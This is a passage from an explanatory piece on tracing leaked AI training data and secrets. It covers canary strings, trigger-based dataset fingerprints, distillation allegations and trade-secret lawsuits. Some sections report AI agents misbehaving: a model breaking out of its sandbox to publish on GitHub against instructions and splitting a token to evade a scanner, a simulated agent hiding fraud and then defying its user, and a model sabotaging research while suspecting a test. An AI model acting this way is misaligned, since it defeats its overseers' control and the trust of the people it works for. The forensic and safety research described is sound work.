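They inserted that canary into a small collection of financial news and trained a model on the collection. The canary ranked first out of the billion. Its exposure was therefore log₂ of a billion (about 29.9) minus log₂ of 1 (0), or about 29.9, the highest possible. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

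If the canary had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0, or 19.9. If it had ranked halfway down the list, its exposure would have been 1. Exposure also depends on the number of possible strings, so ranking first out of 1,000 gives an exposure of only about 10. An investigator who quotes an exposure should therefore also give the number of possible strings.

#### Why a random string gives a known false-alarm rate

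Suppose the owner drew the canary at random and the model never saw it. The model's ranking of the billion strings may be very uneven, perhaps because it favours numbers that look like dates. But the draw had nothing to do with that ranking, so the canary is equally likely to be in any place on the list. The chance that it comes in the top 1,000 is 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. In general, for a canary the model never saw,

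P(exposure ≥ e) ≤ 2^(−e)

An exposure of 10 or more happens by chance at most once in 1,024 tests, and one of 20 or more about once in a million. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the rival's other training data, and nobody has to train a second model. The decoy discount that the lab chose by lottery worked the same way.

The owner can compare the canary with 1,000 alternatives drawn at random instead of ranking all billion strings. If the model was never trained on the canary, the chance that the canary ranks above all 1,000 is 1 in 1,001.

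The guarantee fails if the lab can choose the string after seeing the rival's model. A dishonest lab could query the model, find a string to which it assigns a high probability, and claim to have planted it. The lab should therefore leave a sealed record of the draw with a lawyer before releasing the data. It should also account for the number of tests it runs, because if it plants 1,000 canaries and treats any exposure of 10 or more as proof, it has about a 62 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

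#### When a canary leaves no trace

A model may have been trained on a canary even if the canary's exposure is low. Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times in its training data, which contained billions of word sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace, and even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that appeared four times. Both models are old, so the numbers may not apply to a current one, but one canary in one stolen file could easily go undetected in a large training run.

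Asking the model to recite the string is an even weaker test. In the financial-news experiment, the canary was the most probable string overall and began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. Choosing the most probable digit at each step would therefore have missed the canary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants secret codes in the examples used to adapt a finished model, therefore compares the probabilities of the true code and its alternatives. This comparison can detect a slight effect that doesn't show in the model's answers, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which a rival that has used stolen data is unlikely to provide.

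A high exposure shows that the string was in the training data, but not how it got there. The rival's software may have collected it from a public website along with everything else. If the lab shared the data with several partners, it would also want to know whose copy the rival had.

### Finding which recipient's dataset got out

The lab can turn a dataset into a canary trap by putting a different canary in each partner's copy. *DataDetective* (Wegerhoff, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version for collections of labelled pictures. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina's formula requires the leaked records, but this method is for an owner who has only a suspect model to send pictures to.

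The dataset's owner chooses a few small images, called triggers, such as a rubber duck, a bee or a baseball. It adds each trigger to some pictures in the dataset and gives those pictures a false label. Every recipient's copy has the same triggers but a different combination of labels. In Ann's copy, pictures with a duck might be labelled "truck" and pictures with a bee "frog", while in Ben's copy pictures with a duck are labelled "ship". A model trained on Ann's copy learns to classify almost any picture with a duck in it as a truck.

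With 10 labels and 3 triggers there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations, enough to give each of 200 recipients a different one. To test a suspicious model, the owner adds each trigger to fresh pictures and checks whether the model's answers change. If they do, the owner finds the most common label for each trigger and tests whether the trigger made that label significantly more probable. The combination of labels identifies the recipient. Because each extra trigger multiplies the number of combinations by ten, the owner needs few queries even when there are many recipients.

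Wegerhoff and colleagues tried this on three sets of pictures and two types of model. Marking as little as 1 per cent of the data was enough to identify the leaking recipient every time. With 5, 10 or 15 triggers, they recovered an average of 98 to 100 per cent of a recipient's trigger and label pairs, compared with 0 to 6 per cent on models trained on unmarked data. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than two percentage points. On a set with 30 labels, the triggers produced the intended label only 43 to 75 per cent of the time, but that was still often enough for the tests to find it.

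A single trigger can produce a false match, so the owner should require a match on every trigger. Five triggers, for example, give 100,000 combinations. If the owner assigns 200 of them at random, a model that reacts to all five triggers for some unrelated reason has only a 0.2 per cent chance of matching a recipient.

The experiments cover only models that classify pictures, and the method requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each label. A recipient may also notice a picture of a cat labelled "truck". To make the triggers harder to spot, Wegerhoff and colleagues used image-generating software to blend them into the scene. They then showed ChatGPT 45 pictures and asked whether anything looked suspicious. It flagged 13 of 15 with a crude white square, one of 15 with a blended trigger, and one of 15 with no trigger. But the test didn't include the labels, which are easier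 to check. Two recipients could also compare their copies, find the marked pictures by looking for labels that differ, and delete them. As with a memo, the method identifies the leaked copy but not who passed it on.

### Training a rival model on another model's answers

A rival can also train a model on the answers from a company's model, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a rival does it without permission, no insider has leaked anything. To prove that a rival did this, a company has to show that a set of accounts are linked, that the rival controls them, and that the rival trained a model on the answers.

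#### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs went through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

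In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw. It called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). According to the letter, the campaign involved 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

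Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It names seven Chinese labs: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table shows Anthropic's allegations against four of them, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

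| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | A fixed instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | It sent some of its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them the answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | It forwarded requests from people using its models through other companies' tools |
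| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July | It extracted Claude's reasoning and cleaned it up for its own models |

The September report gives a much higher total for Alibaba than the June letter but mentions far fewer accounts, just over 3,500. The two documents cover different periods, and Anthropic may have found more traffic or grouped the accounts differently. Such totals depend on how accounts are grouped, so readers need to know the grouping rule to judge them.

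#### From accounts to a company

Anthropic says a harmless-looking request for data analysis no longer looks harmless when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the Alibaba accounts all used the same fixed prompt, which let Anthropic treat them as one operation.

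Thousands of strangers won't write the same long prompt by chance, but they might all send it unknowingly if they use an app that adds it to every request. Anthropic could test this by searching public software for the prompt. Shared payment details are harder to explain innocently, unless a reseller pays for all its customers.

None of this identifies who is behind the accounts. For that, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It says request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic hasn't published the details of that metadata, and the evidence could be very strong or fairly weak depending on what they are. A login from a lab's own network is hard to fake, but anyone can type a well-known researcher's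 name into a registration form.

Anthropic's case against MiniMax also used timing. Anthropic says the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The quick switch is weak evidence of distillation, because plenty of ordinary customers try a new model on its first day. The date of detection is more useful evidence. Anthropic detected the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was allegedly training, so it didn't start from a finished product and look back for traffic to match.

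#### The replies

These are allegations by a competitor, not court findings. None of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that, in June, Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic's September report also named SenseTime.

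On 8 September, two days before that report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued their own warning, alleging that six Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from leading American models since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

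The ministry's reply focuses more on whether distillation is wrong than on whether these companies sent the requests. The agencies' warning would be good support for Anthropic if they had their own evidence, but it adds little if they relied on what American AI companies had told them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these labs and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. That interest is a reason to want to see the logs, but it doesn't make it less likely that they exist.

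#### From requests to training

Account records can show which answers a company received, but not whether it trained a model on them, because training happens on the company's own computers. A lab might send a competitor's model thousands of repetitive questions just to measure how good it is. According to Infobae, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen model, and Claude itself to develop its internal training systems. If Alibaba's engineers did ask Claude for help with those systems, their requests may have shown Anthropic what the data was for, which would be much better evidence of training than the number of exchanges.

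Investigators can also examine the rival's finished model. It may use the same turns of phrase as Claude, make the same unusual mistakes or even give its name as Claude. But the public web now contains a great deal of text written by AI models, including conversations that users have posted, so a company that trains on the web will pick some of it up without opening an account.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained deliberately on Claude's answers has a 50 per cent chance of sometimes calling itself Claude, and that one trained only on the public web has a 20 per cent chance. If a model does call itself Claude, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises a 10 per cent suspicion that it was deliberately trained on Claude's answers to about 22 per cent. Anthropic could improve the 20 per cent guess by testing models from companies that nobody suspects.

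The allegation against Moonshot suggests another explanation for a strong resemblance. If a service secretly forwards some questions to Claude, Claude writes those answers, so they provide no evidence about how the company trained its own model. If the company has published its model's weights, an investigator can avoid this problem by running the model on a separate computer.

A company could get stronger evidence by putting something random in the answers it gives to suspicious accounts. For example, it could choose one of 1,000 invented function names at random and have its model use that name in coding examples for those accounts and nowhere else. The chance that the rival's next model would assign that name a higher probability than the other 999 by coincidence is 1 in 1,000. The name would do little harm to an honest customer who received it by mistake. But if that customer posted the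 code on a public website, the rival could pick up the name there, so the company should search the web for it before accusing anyone.

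## When an AI agent is the source of the leak

A company that sells an AI model and whose staff use AI agents has to consider what the agents do with its files, as well as what the model's answers reveal to customers. An agent that can read documents and send email can pass on anything it finds, including things that were never in its training data. It therefore belongs in the access set for every file it can open, alongside the people who can open that file.

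An agent can leak a secret in four ways. Its software may send the vendor data that the user thinks is staying on the laptop. It may publish something against instructions. It may reveal a secret it worked out from records it was allowed to read. Or it may deliberately tell the secret to a rival, a journalist or the authorities.

### A coding tool that uploaded whole projects

In July 2026 the pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The researcher put a file containing a unique marker in a software project, then told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole project, including its version history, to xAI's cloud storage, and the captured upload contained the marker. The same happened with a second project.

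In a test on a 12 GB project, only 192 KB went to the model, while a separate upload had sent about 5.5 GB by the time cereblab stopped recording. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads. The researcher noted that none of this proved that xAI had trained a model on the code.

xAI switched the uploads off, and Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. The company also said it had respected the choice of anyone who disabled uploading, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. That seems to contradict cereblab's test, but the two may be talking about different settings, since another user found an option in a configuration file that did block the upload. Deletion doesn't undo all the harm. Developers whose projects contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data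 after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) pointed out.

xAI also competes with other AI companies, so an engineer at another lab who tried the tool on a work project would have sent that lab's code to a rival. In an earlier case recounted by Quartz, Samsung employees reportedly put confidential source code and a whole meeting into ChatGPT, but they at least knew they were giving the text to a chatbot.

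### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that published its work against instructions. OpenAI had set an internal model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, which was meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results on GitHub as the contest instructed.

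OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. These citations showed where the method had come from, so OpenAI didn't have to infer it. If the contestants had used the method without credit, OpenAI would have seen several outsiders make the same improvement at once, and might have asked its staff who had leaked it.

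Effort is weaker evidence of a wish to reveal secrets in an agent than in an employee. An employee who spent an hour breaking through a security barrier to publish something would look like a deliberate leaker, but this model kept trying at whatever task it had. In another task, it split an access token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told the user why. A person smuggling out secrets would be very unlikely to disclose that.

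### A secret that no document contains

In a hypothetical example from OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out*, an agent compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's and correctly concludes that an unannounced deal is under way. It then adds "the deal is moving" to a briefing for someone who isn't cleared to know. The agent had permission to read both calendars and never opened a confidential document.

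In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested a related risk, that an agent's web searches can reveal private information. They gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both private company documents and the public web. A second model, playing an eavesdropper, saw only the agent's web searches. In one example, the agent searches for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, finds the answer, 15 per cent, in a company document, and then searches the web for something else that was 15 per cent. An eavesdropper who sees all the searches can work out the figure, even though no single search reveals it.

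With one small open model, the eavesdropper recovered all or part of a private fact in 34 per cent of tasks. Training that penalised revealing searches cut this to 6.5 per cent, and the agent answered more questions correctly. An ordinary eavesdropper would probably succeed less than 34 per cent of the time, because Gurung and colleagues let theirs see every search and, in part of the test, told it which questions to answer.

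This kind of disclosure is hard to trace by searching for documents that contain the secret. In the calendar example, that search would lead to the deal file and its readers, none of whom did anything wrong. The access set for the deal should also include every person and agent able to read both calendars.

### Telling outsiders deliberately

In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading models took harmful actions in simulations of blackmail and corporate espionage. The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), includes a simulation in which an agent discloses its user's records. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, runs on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. He wants to tell investors that $180,000 is left to share out, and his files show a $35,000 payment to his own account.

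In one run the agent helped Marcus hide the payment. In another, it sent the investors his figure, then found stronger evidence of the fraud and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop. Later, while he was away, it warned investors not to rely on the notice.

Whether this was a leak depends on who was authorised to know. Telling the lawyer may not have been a leak, since she was already planning to recalculate the figure from the bank statements. Warning the investors is closer to a leak, although many people would approve of it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, but a company can establish that its agent was the source without deciding whether they should.

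Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models would misbehave, so their results don't show how often an agent would do this in a real office. They also treat the models' written reasoning with caution, because it may not accurately explain why a model acted.

### How often agents disclose too much in office work

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary work. It contains 125 simulated office tasks in which an agent has to look things up and then write to someone. Each task normally has four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. The table shows four of the nine models tested, all now fairly old.

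| Model | Tasks with at least one confidential item disclosed | The same, for recipients outside the company | Necessary items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 51% | 46% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 8% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 15% | 53% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate of the nine models, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Nobody in these tasks attacked the agent or tried to trick it. Asking it to be "thorough" raised the disclosure rates, and pointing it towards the relevant documents nearly doubled the share of tasks with a disclosure, according to LeadDev.

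A joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes had a similar result. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival and handling a refund. No agent did all 12 both correctly and safely.

### What logs and reruns can show

An agent usually leaves a better record than a person. If the company logs each step, it can see which files the agent opened and the exact text of every email the agent sent. Investigators should rely on that record rather than the agent's account, because Baek and colleagues found cases where an agent's claims didn't match its actions.

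When part of the record is missing, investigators can restore the agent's original model, instructions and files, run the task many times, and count how often the agent discloses the secret. They can't do this with a human employee. Brian Kelley's investigators, for example, could set him new tests but couldn't repeatedly return him to the original situation.

Suppose a newspaper prints a lab's secret release date the day after an agent emailed a briefing to an outside advertising agency that wasn't authorised to know the date. The email is missing, so the security team reruns the task 100 times, and the agent includes the date in 3 of the emails. The best estimate of its disclosure rate is therefore 3 per cent. This estimate is rough because there were so few disclosures, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8.5 per cent.

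To turn that 3 per cent into the probability that the agent was the source, the team has to compare it with the probabilities of the other explanations. Suppose 20 employees also knew the date, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it (2 per cent in total), and the newspaper had a 1 per cent chance of getting it some other way. If the newspaper would have printed the date in each case, the three explanations are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. The probability of being the source is then 50 per cent for the agent and under 2 per cent for each employee. If the team replaces the 3 per cent with the ends of its confidence interval, the agent's probability could be anywhere from about 25 to 74 per cent.

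The result also depends on which reruns the team counts. Baek and colleagues point out that an agent can seem safe because it failed before reaching the risky step. If 40 of the 100 reruns ended before the agent wrote an email, they aren't comparable with the original run, in which the agent sent one, so the rate is 3 in 60, or 5 per cent. The team should also count only disclosures to the agency, since the date can't have reached the newspaper through an email to the lab's own finance director.

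An agent that seldom leaks information in a single run can still pose a high risk when it is used daily. If the agent wrote 50 such briefings, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of including the date, the chance that at least one included it would be 78 per cent.

Reruns can also help to show why the agent disclosed something. The team might remove one instruction, such as "be thorough", and compare the disclosure rates with and without it. If removing the instruction halves the true rate from 6 to 3 per cent, the team needs about 750 reruns of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 100 of each, it would probably miss the difference.

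### Where reruns go wrong

The rerun may not match the original closely enough. The vendor may have updated the model, or someone may have deleted a file the agent read. The length of the conversation can also matter. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosures of private information rose as much as threefold when two agents exchanged six rounds of messages instead of one, although it tested only fairly small open models. When OpenAI replayed some of its own incidents to test new safeguards, it warned that the model might not repeat what it had done, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

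A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged a research project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion mattered. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured disclosure rate will be too low. Leaving out the runs where it mentions a test doesn't fully solve this, because a model can recognise one without saying so.

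A leak may not appear in the logs at all. When the researcher cereblab first examined Grok Build, they monitored only one program on the computer and saw less than 1 MB leave. They wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, and withdrew the claim after recording all the traffic. The uploads would not have appeared in a log of the agent's actions either, because the agent never took an action to upload anything. Companies therefore also need a record of what leaves their network.

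If software decides which reruns count as disclosures, a person should check the ones it flags. Fu and colleagues' automated judge agreed with people 83 to 91 per cent of the time. A judge that wrongly flagged even 2 per cent of harmless emails would produce about two false disclosures in 100 reruns, so most of the three disclosures in the example could be false.

### When an employee gets the blame

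Ben, a hypothetical engineer at the lab, asks a coding agent to fix one bug. Network records show that 5 GB went from his laptop to cloud storage outside the company that night, under his login. The upload includes files he had no reason to open. This looks like theft to a security team that remembers the Linwei Ding case at Google.

If the tool uploads every project it works on, though, the upload is equally likely whether Ben is a thief or an ordinary user, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The destination counts slightly in his favour, because the storage belongs to the vendor and a thief would normally send files somewhere he could retrieve them. The tool may also have kept its own record of uploads. One Grok Build user found a log on his machine with 339 upload entries covering four projects. In one session, the tool had treated his entire home directory as the project.

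The quickest test is to install the same version of the tool on a clean laptop, give it a harmless project containing a canary string, and ask it to reply "OK". If the tool uploads the project, Ben may have done nothing more than use it. A few runs are enough, because the upload is automatic, not something the agent does 3 per cent of the time. The team should run the test soon, before the vendor changes the software. xAI turned off Grok Build's uploads from its own servers within days of cereblab's report, so someone testing it a week later could have concluded that the tool was harmless and Ben was lying.

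Ben may still have broken a rule by using a tool the lab hadn't approved. But it would be hard to call him careless if the vendor had told him his code was safe. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* says xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code.

Agents that work under an employee's login cause the same confusion inside the company. OpenAI reports that its long-running model noticed that something it had been using was missing, then tried without a good reason to access other employees' computing resources. The attempts failed, but a log that records only account names could make them look like an employee snooping on colleagues. Giving each agent its own account would prevent this.

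A real leaker could exploit the same confusion by telling an agent to send a file and then claiming that it did so unprompted. The log of instructions should settle the matter if it survives. If it doesn't, the team can rerun the agent with the instructions the employee claims to have given. The employee's story becomes less likely if the agent doesn't send the file in any of 100 reruns, but an agent that sends it 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing that result.

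## How strong the evidence must be before someone is accused

After 100 reruns of the coding agent, Ben's employer still has only a probability that he stole the files, and it has to decide what to do about him. Call that probability q. Let a be the cost of punishing an innocent person and b the cost of leaving a leaker in place. Dismissing Ben is a mistake only if he is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × a. Keeping him is a mistake only if he is the leaker, so its expected cost is q × b. Dismissal is therefore the better choice when

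q × b > (1 − q) × a, which means q > a/(a + b)

If accusing an innocent person is nine times as harmful as failing to accuse a guilty one, the probability of guilt should be at least 90 per cent before anyone is accused. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 91 per cent. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly the standard that English and American courts apply in civil cases such as *Vardy v Rooney*.

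The company should act when the odds of guilt exceed a/b. To raise the probability of guilt from a prior of 2 per cent to 90 per cent, it needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 441. From 0.3 per cent, the generous estimate for a randomly chosen Meta employee, it needs about 3,000. Friendship with a reporter had a likelihood ratio of 100 in the earlier example, which is well below both figures.

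A wrongly dismissed person loses their job and reputation. The real leaker may also keep leaking once the company stops looking, just as Hanssen kept spying while the FBI pursued Brian Kelley. Leaving a leaker in place adds only future harm, because dismissing someone doesn't make a published secret confidential again.

### Cheap precautions first

Other responses harm an innocent person much less, so they need much less evidence. In this invented example, each response would prevent 100 units of harm if the suspicion were right.

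| Step | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Change a shared password | 1 | 1% |
| Remove someone's access to one project for a month | 5 | 5% |
| Question someone and search their work account | 50 | 33% |
| Dismiss someone | 900 | 90% |
| Accuse someone publicly | 4,900 | 98% |

The decision to change a password depends on how likely it is that somebody unauthorised has it, so the company needn't suspect anyone in particular. If a search tool flags an employee and there is a one-in-eight chance that they are the source, that is enough to justify removing their access to one project but far from enough to justify dismissing them. Removing one person's access can itself look like an accusation, though, so it is fairer to narrow access for the whole team.

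Easy precautions also raise the threshold for dismissal. If narrowing access prevents 80 of the 100 units of harm, dismissal can prevent only the other 20, and the threshold rises from 90 to about 98 per cent. A company that has already restricted access to a project therefore has less reason to dismiss anyone quickly.

Dismissing everyone on a shortlist is hard to justify even if the leaker is certainly on it. With three suspects and the same figures, dismissing all three would prevent 100 units of harm and inflict 1,800 on the two innocent people. A company that applies a 90 per cent threshold correctly will still make mistakes. If Meta had been exactly 90 per cent sure about each of the roughly 20 people it dismissed in 2025, it should have expected about two of them to be innocent.

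### What xAI had to allege about OpenAI

Most employees in California work "at will", so a company can usually dismiss them without proving anything. But to win a lawsuit against a rival, the company has to show what the rival itself did, and evidence against a former employee may not be enough.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI said two of them had taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that she dismissed it because xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI received the files, put them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them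 over. xAI had alleged that several people who left had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal and had downloaded files while negotiating.

Some American states let a company argue that a former employee who takes a similar job at a rival will inevitably use the company's secrets. California doesn't, because allowing that argument would work much like a ban on joining a competitor, and the state prohibits such bans. Before the February hearing, Lin wrote that one of xAI's arguments came within "a hair's breadth" of making mere possession of a secret unlawful, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

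xAI's own precautions had also weakened its case. It had obtained a court order keeping one of the two engineers out of OpenAI, which then withdrew his job offer. Since he never started work there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

In March xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). She dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June, this time without allowing xAI to revise it again (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

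By then the case depended on one recruiting presentation, in which the engineer had allegedly disclosed how xAI trained its Grok 4 model. Beck Reed Riden's later commentary, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, sets out what the court would have had to infer. It would have had to infer that the engineer showed or read out a slide marked "confidential", that OpenAI's staff took this to mean confidential to xAI rather than an instruction to him to keep the recruitment process secret, and that they realised the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. Each step had an innocent explanation. If each inference had a 60 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, an invented figure, the chance that all three were true would be only about 22 per cent.

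When an innocent explanation is equally plausible, the company suing has to allege facts that tend to rule it out, which means facts with a likelihood ratio above 1. Lin also held that OpenAI wouldn't have been liable for passively hearing a secret that a candidate volunteered. Asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

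The ruling doesn't establish that nobody took xAI's files. heise online's *AI secrets* noted that when Lin decided the case, xAI could still appeal and was suing the engineer separately. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that on 30 September a judge refused OpenAI's request for $1 million in legal fees because xAI's claims, though they failed, weren't "objectively specious". xAI's evidence was therefore too weak for the lawsuit to succeed, but not so weak that bringing it was an abuse.

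### How Apple's complaint differs

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July, less than a month after xAI lost. It also sued OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. No court has ruled on whether any of them took or used a trade secret.

Liu, an engineer, joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop, used a login bug to reach its shared folders, and downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that he advised a colleague still at Apple on how to copy files without alerting its security team. Such conduct would be active acquisition, which xAI hadn't been able to allege against OpenAI.

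OpenAI defends Liu in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). It published messages in which Apple employees kept asking him, after his last day on 22 January, where files were and what the team had decided about a product. In March, someone who had been added to one of these conversations called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave. OpenAI also blames Apple for failing to close the accounts of people who resign.

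The messages make it unsurprising that Liu was still discussing Apple's files, but they don't explain why he would download dozens of them. Apple's server logs may help to settle this. If he opened each file soon after a colleague asked about it, he was probably helping that colleague. Downloads of files on subjects nobody had raised would be much stronger evidence for Apple. Apple says that the other people affected by the bug don't seem to have taken anything, which is a useful comparison, but there were very few of them.

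Tan, a former Apple vice president, is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he used an internal codename to ask a job candidate about the plan for an unannounced product, and told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, and that he followed normal recruiting standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). An engineer could innocently show an interviewer a part from a phone already on sale, so it matters which parts Tan allegedly asked for.

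Apple relies on an internal document marked "Need to Know", which describes its security checks on departing staff, to show that OpenAI knew it was getting secrets. Apple alleges that Tan and his colleagues passed the document to people who hadn't yet resigned. It also says OpenAI got an Apple supplier to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed. If the supplier's records confirm this, Apple would have evidence from outside OpenAI that OpenAI used its secrets.

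Apple and OpenAI disagree about whether Apple raised its concerns before suing. Apple says OpenAI ignored a letter in February. OpenAI says Apple's lawyer wrote to the wrong person after confusing two surnames and never raised the specific allegations in the lawsuit. But in the emails OpenAI published, the lawyer says only that his second message, sent a few minutes after the first, was meant for someone else.

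#### The October orders

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices. Davila approved the agreement two days later, ending Apple's request for an injunction without a ruling on whether anyone had taken a secret, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

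OpenAI says that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets, so by its own account such a promise is a small burden, and fairly weak evidence would justify asking for it. Inspecting devices is more intrusive. When Apple proposed to search every device and storage system that held its secrets, Davila called it a "huge ask".

The judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over its interview guides for candidates from Apple, but refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research files on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). Apple will therefore learn more about how OpenAI recruited people before it learns what OpenAI's engineers did with any Apple information they brought.

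On 27 November OpenAI filed its own claims against Apple. OpenAI alleges that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI moved more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and then presented details of an unreleased product to senior Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets through the employee. According to bdnews24's *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), the trial begins on 19 July 2027 and neither company has proved its allegations.

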